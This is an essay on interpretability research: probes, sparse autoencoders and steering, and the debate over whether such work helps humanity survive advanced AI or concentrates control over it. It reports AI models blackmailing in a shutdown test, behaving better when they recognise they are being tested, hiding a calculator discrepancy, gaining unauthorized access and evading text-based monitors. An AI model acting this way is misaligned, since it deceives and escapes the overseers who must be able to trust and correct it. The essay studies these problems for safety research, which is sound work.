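# Interpretability research and its mixed effects on human survival and on control over AI

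## What interpretability tools do and the two effects in question

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers hope to use it to catch deceptive or dangerous models before they do harm. The same research may also speed up AI progress, give people more confidence in a model than the evidence supports, encourage them to hand over more decisions to AI, and let companies or governments set a model's values more precisely. Its value therefore depends on how it affects both whether humanity survives advanced AI and, if it does, who directs AI and for what ends. Interpretability can improve one of these outcomes while worsening the other.

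### Why a trained model is opaque to its makers

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The developers of a language model instead choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model writes useful text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain.

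*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might solve such sums by carrying, but the model used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. The review defines success in understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

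A model's opacity matters most when its outputs can mislead. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair, which gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed the executive, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. Perhaps it would refuse to blackmail anyone, or perhaps it refrains only because it internally represents the scenario as staged. Its written replies may not show which explanation is correct, because a model can represent something internally without ever stating it.

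### Tools that read activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends. When Sonnet 4.5 reads the email about the affair, it computes new activations for each token, and a person would learn almost nothing from looking at the raw numbers.

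A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. It is usually a particular combination of many activation values or, geometrically, a direction in the space of possible activations. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting these patterns overlap, so most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document on the model's testing, reports that a feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" activates on false statements and made-up terms and makes the model more likely to output words such as "fake" and "fraud".

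Anthropic found that feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. The penalty favours features that each stand for a single concept. In an invented example, the activation at one word of the blackmail emails might come out as 0.9 of "fictional content", 0.5 of "business email" and 0.3 of "threat", with every other entry at zero. People, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic used this method to compare Sonnet 4.5 at an early stage of its later training with the finished model. On two of four sets of misconduct tests, "fake or suspicious content" was the feature whose activity had risen most. The method cannot detect a concept that is missing from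 the dictionary.

A probe works from the other end. The researcher chooses a property in advance and trains a small classifier to read it from the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for the difference between a test and ordinary use, in six models whose weights are public. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the activation *a* at the last token of each prompt, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one:

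v = (1/16) × Σ [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)], and v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The score of any new prompt x is the product a(x) · v̂. A higher score means that the activation looks more like ordinary use and less like a test. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a single pair of prompts gave (3, 1) for the user and (1, 1) for the evaluator. The difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new prompt with the activation (1.2, 5) scores 1.2, much nearer to the evaluator's 1 than to the user's 3.

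At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a real user's message above a test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no verbal sign that the model had registered a test. A probe shows only that information is present, and Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that high accuracy does not establish that the model uses that information.

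Some newer tools turn activations into words. Anthropic's "J-lens" finds the internal pattern for each word in a model's vocabulary that makes the model more likely to use that word later. It uses these patterns to list words for each point in a text. On the blackmail test, the list included "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token.

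Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that describes a model's activations in whole sentences. It uses three copies of the model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations, another learns to write a short text about each activation, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, on the theory that a text must contain much of what an activation encodes if the activation can be rebuilt from it. In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but the tool's text for that run included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The texts indicated awareness of a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary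 conversations.

These texts can be wrong. One of them attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that contained no such words. Errors of that kind are easy to catch, but nobody can directly check a claim about a model's beliefs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) therefore tests the tool indirectly. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the awareness of being tested that the tool reported fell or stayed level in all eleven tests, although several of the falls were within noise. The researchers advise readers to trust themes that recur over several tokens and to doubt isolated details.

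### Steering

Steering means adding to or subtracting from a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. The new activation is a + αc, where a is the original activation, c is a feature or probe direction scaled to the usual size of an activation, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering too strongly can damage the model's output. Heidari and colleagues got empty replies from one model at some settings.

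In the blackmail test, Anthropic switched off Sonnet 4.5's patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, then gave it the emails again. The model now sometimes threatened blackmail. It therefore seems to have avoided blackmail before partly because of signs that the scenario was staged. The experiment does not predict what the model would do in a real office, since disabling a pattern may put it in a state that no real email would produce. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In related experiments for the system card, suppressing such patterns could raise the rate of misconduct, mostly compliance with harmful requests, but never above the rates of two earlier Claude models.

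### Reading a model, explaining an incident, changing a model

Reading a model means trying to work out what its activations represent without changing the model. A developer can do this before release, as with the blackmail test, or run a probe on every reply once the model is in use.

Researchers can use interpretability tools to explain something a model has already done. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their text-writing tool to such a conversation and found references to Russian long before the reply began, which led them to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another incident, the model used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492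 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The tool's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and drawn on that result. They referred to deception only at the token where the wrong report appeared, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An observer could not have determined this from the transcript alone.

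Steering changes a model's behaviour only while someone applies it, whereas changes to the weights persist. Value editing means using knowledge of a model's internals to change what it favours or refuses, whether by steering, altering weights or guiding training. Naseem, for instance, describes steering that shifts a model between utilitarian and duty-based reasoning.

Reading a model's internal representations and changing them serve different purposes but use many of the same methods, so someone who can do the first has much of what they need to do the second. Researchers often confirm a reading by making a change. For example, when Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. When Anthropic replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer became 6.

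The overlap is incomplete, however, because a direction that works well for detection can work poorly for steering. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instructed the open model Llama 3.3 70B to hide its knowledge of dangerous subjects, and its accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 15.6%. Their probe could tell tests from ordinary use fairly well, but steering along its direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder restored at most 25%, while a short addition to the prompt restored 83%.

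### The survival effect and the control effect

The survival effect of an advance in interpretability is how it changes the chance that humanity avoids extinction or permanent overthrow by AI. The control effect is how it changes who directs AI and for what ends, and so how good the future is if humanity survives. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar division in *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay published by Forethought. He separates the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, which he calls Surviving, from the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, which he calls Flourishing. He treats the concentration of power among a few people, and the values people give advanced AI, as matters of Flourishing.

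An AI takeover counts here as a failure of survival even if it leaves people alive, because the survivors would have lost power over the future. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power when they are going egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other human group controls them. Its author guesses that a takeover would cause literal extinction about 25% of the time, leaving some humans alive in the other 75%, and would kill about half of all living people in expectation. The author calls the subject very speculative, and one commenter saw at most a 10 to 15% chance that such AIs would care about humans even a little, which would make extinction much more likely.

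Control involves two questions, whether people keep control over AI and which people do. A permanent seizure of power by AI already counts under survival. Lesser losses count under control, such as when officials approve an AI system's recommendations without checking them any more, though they could still overrule them. A lasting transfer of power that people agree to also counts under control, because Redwood's definition excludes power that AIs gain through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. The second question is about the controller, which is the company, state or person able to decide what a model values and whom it obeys. If an AI perfectly obeys a dictator, a human is still in charge, but nearly everyone else has lost their say.

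Interpretability research can make humanity more likely to survive while leaving power with far fewer people. Suppose a laboratory develops a reliable way to find and remove hidden goals in a model, which reduces the danger of an AI takeover. The head of government then orders the laboratory to find and remove whatever makes the model refuse unlawful commands, and the same method works.

Now suppose that university researchers publish a method that lets any outside auditor check whether a model secretly favours its maker. Companies can no longer hide such loyalties, and control over AI spreads more widely. But the publication also explains how models carry out long chains of reasoning, and rival laboratories use it to build much stronger systems before anyone knows how to make those systems safe. The publication therefore improves control while worsening the odds of survival. Nobody in this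 case has misused the research, since Sharkey and colleagues list better training and more efficient running of models among the field's own goals.

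## The case that interpretability improves the odds of survival

Interpretability could help humanity survive advanced AI by revealing dangerous goals that ordinary testing can miss. Developers judge a model mainly by what it writes and does, so a model with such goals could pass their tests by behaving well whenever it recognizes that it is being tested. Its internal computations should be harder to fake. If researchers can find dangerous goals there, developers can correct the model before it has much power, and governments and rival companies will have stronger evidence to justify slowing down together. Amodei makes most of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

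### From a hidden goal to a correction

Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the blackmail test partly because it recognized signs of staging, and the same seems to be true of other tests. The model showed no misconduct on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which check whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. When Anthropic's researchers steered it to be less aware of being tested, its rate of misconduct rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

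A model's internals may reveal more than its outputs because training mostly rewards outputs, which pushes them towards whatever the graders approve of. Activations come under less pressure to look harmless, as long as developers do not also reward the model for passing checks on its internals. A model that carries out a plan also has to compute the plan somewhere, even if it never writes it down.

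Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text more easily than activations, and Anthropic tries not to reward or punish it, so that it stays informative. However, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had let the reward depend on this reasoning in 8% of training episodes, so training can accidentally put pressure on a model to make its written reasoning look good.

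Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. Amodei compares this process to a doctor taking an MRI scan, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it worked. In the long run, he wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. In an early trial at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

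Early detection matters because the harm from a flawed model can spread. Anthropic assesses dangers such as a model undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupting its successors' training data. Developers who find a dangerous goal before any of this happens can retrain or withhold that one model, but if they find it afterwards, they may have to distrust everything the model worked on.

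Good evidence could also persuade people who do not yet believe in the danger. In 2025 Amodei thought that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, only theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. Researchers might settle more of that dispute if they could catch a model "red-handed", with its intentions visible in its activations. Some evidence has since come from behaviour alone. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Observers can agree on what the models did and still disagree about why, and developers would need different measures for a reckless model than for one scheming against them. Interpretability could help tell the two apart, though a rival government might not believe what an American company found in its own model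 with its own tools.

The benefit depends on each of these steps. Suppose 50 of 100 dangerous models would pass behavioural tests, interpretability catches 20 of those 50, and developers fix or withhold 15 of the 20. Interpretability would then have prevented 15 failures. Catching the other 50 models with interpretability would prevent no more failures, because behavioural tests would have caught them anyway.

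### The race between understanding and capability

Much of the danger in this argument comes from models that do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Interpretability therefore has to mature before those models are built.

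Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In 2025 he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable MRI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. On those dates, the most powerful systems could arrive three to nine years before the tool meant to check them. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

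To narrow the gap, Amodei urged companies and universities to put more researchers on the problem. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they test their models, but not to mandate scans yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He also supported limits on chip exports to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached that point at the same time, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

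A delay of a year or two would not fully close the gap implied by Amodei's dates. But in his view partial progress still helps, because each advance in interpretability lets researchers find more problems. His argument requires interpretability to gain on capability, however, and research that speeds up both could leave developers no better prepared for the models they build.

### Where interpretability enters a safety case

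A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. It divides one broad claim into narrower claims that people can check more easily. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has this structure. It concerns the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems will tamper with them, or with the organization's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument, in shortened form, is:

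- Main claim: Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage.
  - Supporting claim: The model is very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations.
    - Evidence from experience: Similar earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use, and Anthropic's training gives models little incentive to develop such goals.
    - Evidence from behaviour: Simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use and outside testing revealed no such goals.
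    - Evidence from interpretability: Investigations of the model's internals revealed none either.
    - Evidence from capability tests: The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this one.
  - Supporting claim: If the model did attempt sabotage, security and monitoring would make it very difficult to succeed.
    - Evidence from capability tests: The model has a limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to carry out complex long-term plans.

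Interpretability matters most when Anthropic argues from a model's good behavior that it has no dangerous goals. Even if the model passes every test, a sceptic can reply that it recognized the tests. Anthropic therefore needs evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

The company's April 2026 update on Mythos Preview gives an example of such evidence. Researchers suppressed the patterns linked to awareness of being tested, then measured the model's behaviour again. It cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If the model had avoided deception only because it recognized the tests, the researchers would have expected a larger change.

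Anthropic gives this result limited weight. It had no direct evidence that the steering would reliably expose hidden misconduct, and it did not use steering in its most realistic test settings. It relies mainly on monitoring the model's real work inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognize. Interpretability adds some support to the company's conclusion, but Anthropic would probably have reached it anyway.

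That conclusion has become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. By April 2026 Anthropic considered the risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August it raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

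Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims, the first of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models are better at acting covertly, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes. Better interpretability could reduce both uncertainties.

Outsiders could check only part of this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Reviewers in that position can judge whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but they cannot repeat its measurements of a model's activations.

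### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

While Anthropic was beginning to use interpretability in its risk reports, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer entire networks and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

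Results with sparse autoencoders were a major reason for the change. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. But nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a smaller error would let researchers do. The team had also predicted that probes built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. When Anthropic wanted to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the best method used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things that researchers had not thought to look for.

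In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on the change, Nanda argued for testing research on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Suppose the goal is to stop future models from acting differently during tests. Researchers find a current model that does this and try to suppress the behaviour, starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or training a probe. They develop something more complicated only if those methods fail. A poorly chosen task can mislead them. For instance, a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly admit to lying could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

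Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. The team had mainly aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, including research on how models generalize from their training.

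Written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier sign came from a test Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, in which models had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote long reasoning, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low, but as it rises, a monitor that reads only text will miss more. Lindsey's team therefore wants to improve monitoring that reads activations directly.

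The other pressure came from real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was computing when it acted and what in its situation led it to act. They need answers now, and a partial account of one model's behaviour may be enough.

These changes make the case for interpretability more modest but easier to test. Amodei's proposed "MRI" would let developers say with some confidence that a model has no serious hidden problems. The pragmatic tools can find some problems that other methods miss, but they cannot detect everything, so developers must combine them with behavioural tests, monitoring and security.

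### Whether the turn gives up too much

Critics think the field is abandoning the kind of research most likely to solve alignment. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that researchers who plan around measurable impact within ten years will miss deep discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The commenter complained that much of AI safety now pursues marginal improvements and no longer tries to understand intelligence well enough to solve alignment.

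A focus on metrics could also lead researchers to unintentionally neglect understanding. Studying a model's internals often takes more work than changing a prompt. If researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on a chosen task, they may drop one that explains a great deal about models but does not yet improve any score.

Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes from marginal improvements, which can reduce the risk substantially even if nothing "solves" alignment. The DeepMind team adds that a proxy task can test how well researchers understand a model. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to discover it. Researchers can also use a theory about a model's internals to predict what will happen when someone changes them. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful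 requests, removing that direction should make it comply. The team wants some ambitious work to continue as one bet among several.

These replies address the worry about metrics better than the worry about deep discoveries. A good task can reward understanding, but researchers can design one only for questions they already know how to ask. Part of the DeepMind team's answer is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within two to five years, so the team especially values work that would produce useful results in that period. Someone who expects AGI much later, or who thinks partial tools will fail against much more capable models, has more reason to fund the ambitious research.

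That research may also be more likely to succeed than the DeepMind team thinks. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who disputes the common view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and concluded that about 90% of its neurons had one main job, while only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, and understanding a whole network might be far more practical than they had assumed. Africa calls this a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

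## The case that it adds little safety or lowers the odds

Some critics of interpretability think it produces little safety for the talent and money it absorbs. Others worry that if it worked, people could use their understanding of AI models to build much stronger ones. Both arguments took shape in essays from 2023, when no leading chatbot was publicly known to use any interpretability technique. In each outline below, the key premise is the one the conclusion depends on most.

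### Little safety for the cost

Neel Nanda had compiled a list of 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through the list and rejected most of it. His main target was auditing for deception, which means inspecting a model's internals to find out whether it is deceiving its developers. His argument is roughly:

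- Premise: The main reason to study a model's internals is to discover deception.
- Premise: Interpretability tools are far from being able to do this reliably.
- Key premise: Other methods can detect or prevent deception more easily.
- Premise: AI safety has few researchers, and too many of the new ones choose interpretability.
- Conclusion: Interpretability adds little safety for its cost, and many people in the field should work on something else.

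To show how weak the tools were, Charbel-Raphaël cited Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability. Hubinger thought that only the two highest levels would help against deception, and Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, but might still take the opportunity if one arose.

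Finding a suspicious feature would not settle whether a model is dangerous either. A feature that activates on guns may show only that the model can recognize a gun. In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël similarly distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Part of a model's plan may also be outside the network, for example if the model looks up a recipe and follows it.

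He thought developers would learn more from reading what models write. In his view, the first human-level AI could not work out how to take over the world in a single pass through its network, so it would have to write out some of its reasoning, probably in English. He thought a set of hypotheses along these lines had about a 60% chance of being true, while Fabien Roger, who proposed them, gave them 20%.

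Hubinger replied that he thought the alternatives were harder than interpretability. Studying deception by other means may not teach researchers how to discourage it, and a model can deceive without writing out its deception in readable form. The decline in readable reasoning that Lindsey reported has since strengthened Hubinger's reply, because it makes such reasoning a weaker substitute for interpretability than Charbel-Raphaël expected.

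The rest of his argument has held up better. In his review he admitted that calling auditing for deception "out of reach" was too strong, and that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. But he still thought it was much simpler to look for deception without interpretability. He could not name a technique for reverse-engineering models that outperformed older methods on any realistic task other than understanding a model's internals.

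Charbel-Raphaël also quoted Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who objected that a model found safe by an audit would have been safe without it. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, its developer withholds it, but a less careful company may release a similar one. This objection also applies to behavioural tests, so it gives no reason to prefer them. But it suggests that any test prevents more harm when companies and governments have agreed on how to respond to a bad result. Charbel-Raphaël therefore wanted more people to work on governance. He argued that enough coordination could prevent a catastrophe but that no amount of interpretability could do so alone, since atomic bombs are still dangerous even though people fully understand how they work.

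### The value of understanding

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought this was the wrong way to judge new science. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he argued that breakthroughs make things possible that nobody could have listed beforehand, just as no one could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was enough to recommend it.

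Charbel-Raphaël answered that this "proves too much", since people could defend almost any research this way. He saw no alternative to examining each research programme and its difficulties. Ngo replied that many of the criticisms amounted to not seeing how a technique could work, which is to be expected before anyone has invented it. He also thought most coordination research was shallow, because it helps people act now but does not teach them how to do better in the long run.

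Ngo's reply is a good reason to fund some interpretability research, but it does not show how much to fund. He agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about interpretability. The person who ran the programme replied that these projects were meant to teach engineering skills, so they are weak evidence of where people went on to work.

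Some sceptics doubt that AI needs this kind of analysis, because they see AI as an engineering field that advances by trying things and keeping what works. Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, compares this to epidemiologists saying they do not need genetics. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that good causal theories eventually lead to new techniques and products, and that interpretability has already led to better models.

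Potts finds it much harder to answer the charge that interpretability has not made AI safer, and in 2025 he still had no success story to offer. He cited the time OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to look inside the model. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually.

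Potts could now point to a few modest successes, such as Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda cites, and the discovery of the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. These cases undermine the claim that the field has produced nothing useful for safety, but they do not show that it was the best use of the researchers' time.

### Explaining a complex system from its parts

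The tools may also be weak because of what they are trying to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, criticize attempts to explain a model's behaviour through particular neurons and circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together. They argue:

- Premise: Advanced AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour results from countless weak interactions between their parts.
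- Key premise: Any explanation of such a system that is short enough for a person to grasp will leave out many unusual cases.
- Premise: Unusual cases are often where the danger lies.
- Conclusion: Explaining models from their smallest parts upwards is unlikely to make them safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain a model with terabytes of weights in about a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. Meteorologists, similarly, do not forecast the weather by following every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the neurons involved in a single task, and those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

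Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed in his response to Charbel-Raphaël that a full explanation of a model might be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. People could not read all of it, though they might be able to search it for answers to particular questions.

Greenblatt also warned that existing explanations can seem more complete than they are. A model learns the easiest patterns early, and later improvements take far more training. One well-known study explained how part of an image model detects curves, and its explanation accounted for about half of that part's contribution to performance. Greenblatt thought the explanation had probably captured less than 10% of what that part had learned in training.

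Park argues in *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in some environment may be to run it in that exact environment. Simpler models of the agent could reliably predict only some aspects of its behaviour. A realistic test of a dangerous model may itself be dangerous, and if Park is right, developers cannot use interpretability to avoid this problem.

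Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part. Biologists study much messier systems without giving up. This is a good reason to expect progress, but being able to inspect every part of a system does not guarantee that it has a short explanation.

Vaintrob answers more directly in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He agrees that understanding every neuron is neither likely nor desirable. But an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without studying each crystal in the steel, because those details affect the bridge only through a few properties, such as strain and heat. A language model may have similar layers of organization. Deception would then be a high-level behaviour, and a monitor could look for it among the few high-level behaviours active at each token. Vaintrob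 presents this as a plausible story and has not shown that models work this way.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept part of this reply. They favour studying patterns spread across many neurons, then amplifying or suppressing them to change how a model behaves, as many probes and steering methods do. Their argument therefore counts against reverse-engineering whole networks, but not against interpretability in general. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have since largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

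### Deception hidden beyond detection

A more sweeping argument draws on cryptography:

- Premise: A large network could contain deceptive behaviour that no feasible inspection would reveal, much as a good cipher hides a message.
- Key premise: Training could produce a model that hides its deception this well.
- Conclusion: Interpretability can never rule out deception.

Vaintrob accepts that such networks are possible in theory, and that one perhaps no larger than GPT-3 could hide its deception from any friendly AI that would fit in the universe. But he doubts that ordinary training would produce one, because networks learn only certain kinds of algorithm, and these are not the ones best at concealment. He compares this to checking software, where no method can verify every possible program, but engineers can prove that many particular programs behave correctly, including versions of the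 Linux operating system's core.

Vaintrob's reply is more convincing for models whose developers keep their deception detectors out of training. If developers punish a model whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, training may favour deceptive thoughts that the detector cannot read, even if those thoughts are never as secure as a cipher.

He does not claim to have shown that interpretability will succeed, and he considers none of his hopeful scenarios more than 50% likely. He takes most seriously the objection that the field is moving too slowly. He thinks it very likely that strange and powerful AI will arrive before researchers have even messy ways to track deception. Some messy tools now exist, such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the rigged calculator, but these tools are still far from being able to rule out deception.

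### Why success could be dangerous

Earlier objections were that interpretability cannot do enough, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that it could cause harm if it succeeds. Someone could believe both that the field will waste effort if it fails and that it will do harm if it works, though evidence for one view tends to weaken the other. For instance, if nobody can reduce a large model to a simple explanation, nobody can use that explanation to build a cheaper and stronger model.

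Soares made his argument in 2023, and Charbel-Raphaël drew on it in his critique:

- Premise: Researchers who understood AI models well enough would also see how to make them more capable.
- Key premise: They would discover major improvements in capability before they understood models well enough to prevent a catastrophe.
- Premise: Once researchers publish their findings, any developer can use them.
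- Conclusion: Interpretability researchers should start keeping some of their work private before they reach that point.

The order of discovery matters most. Suppose open research leads to a much cheaper training method after three years and a reliable test for deception after eight. For the five years in between, companies could build stronger models without being able to reliably check them for deception. The same two discoveries would be far less dangerous if the test came first.

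Charbel-Raphaël gave a reason to expect the dangerous order: developers can quickly measure whether a new idea makes a model faster or more capable, but they have no clear measure of safety. He also quoted Peter Barnett, who expected interpretability to become more useful to developers as models grow. Developers have made many of their advances by trial and error. This becomes expensive with very large models, so they may look for ideas in research on how models work. Potts, in defending the field, cites new model designs inspired by interpretability, though this doesn't settle how large such gains are.

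Soares nevertheless wanted the field of interpretability to grow, and he counted it among the best research that many people can contribute to a little at a time. In 2023 he guessed that it was not yet close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities. He proposed a network of researchers from different organizations who would share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the most capable models. He thought it much more urgent for people working directly on capabilities to stop publishing.

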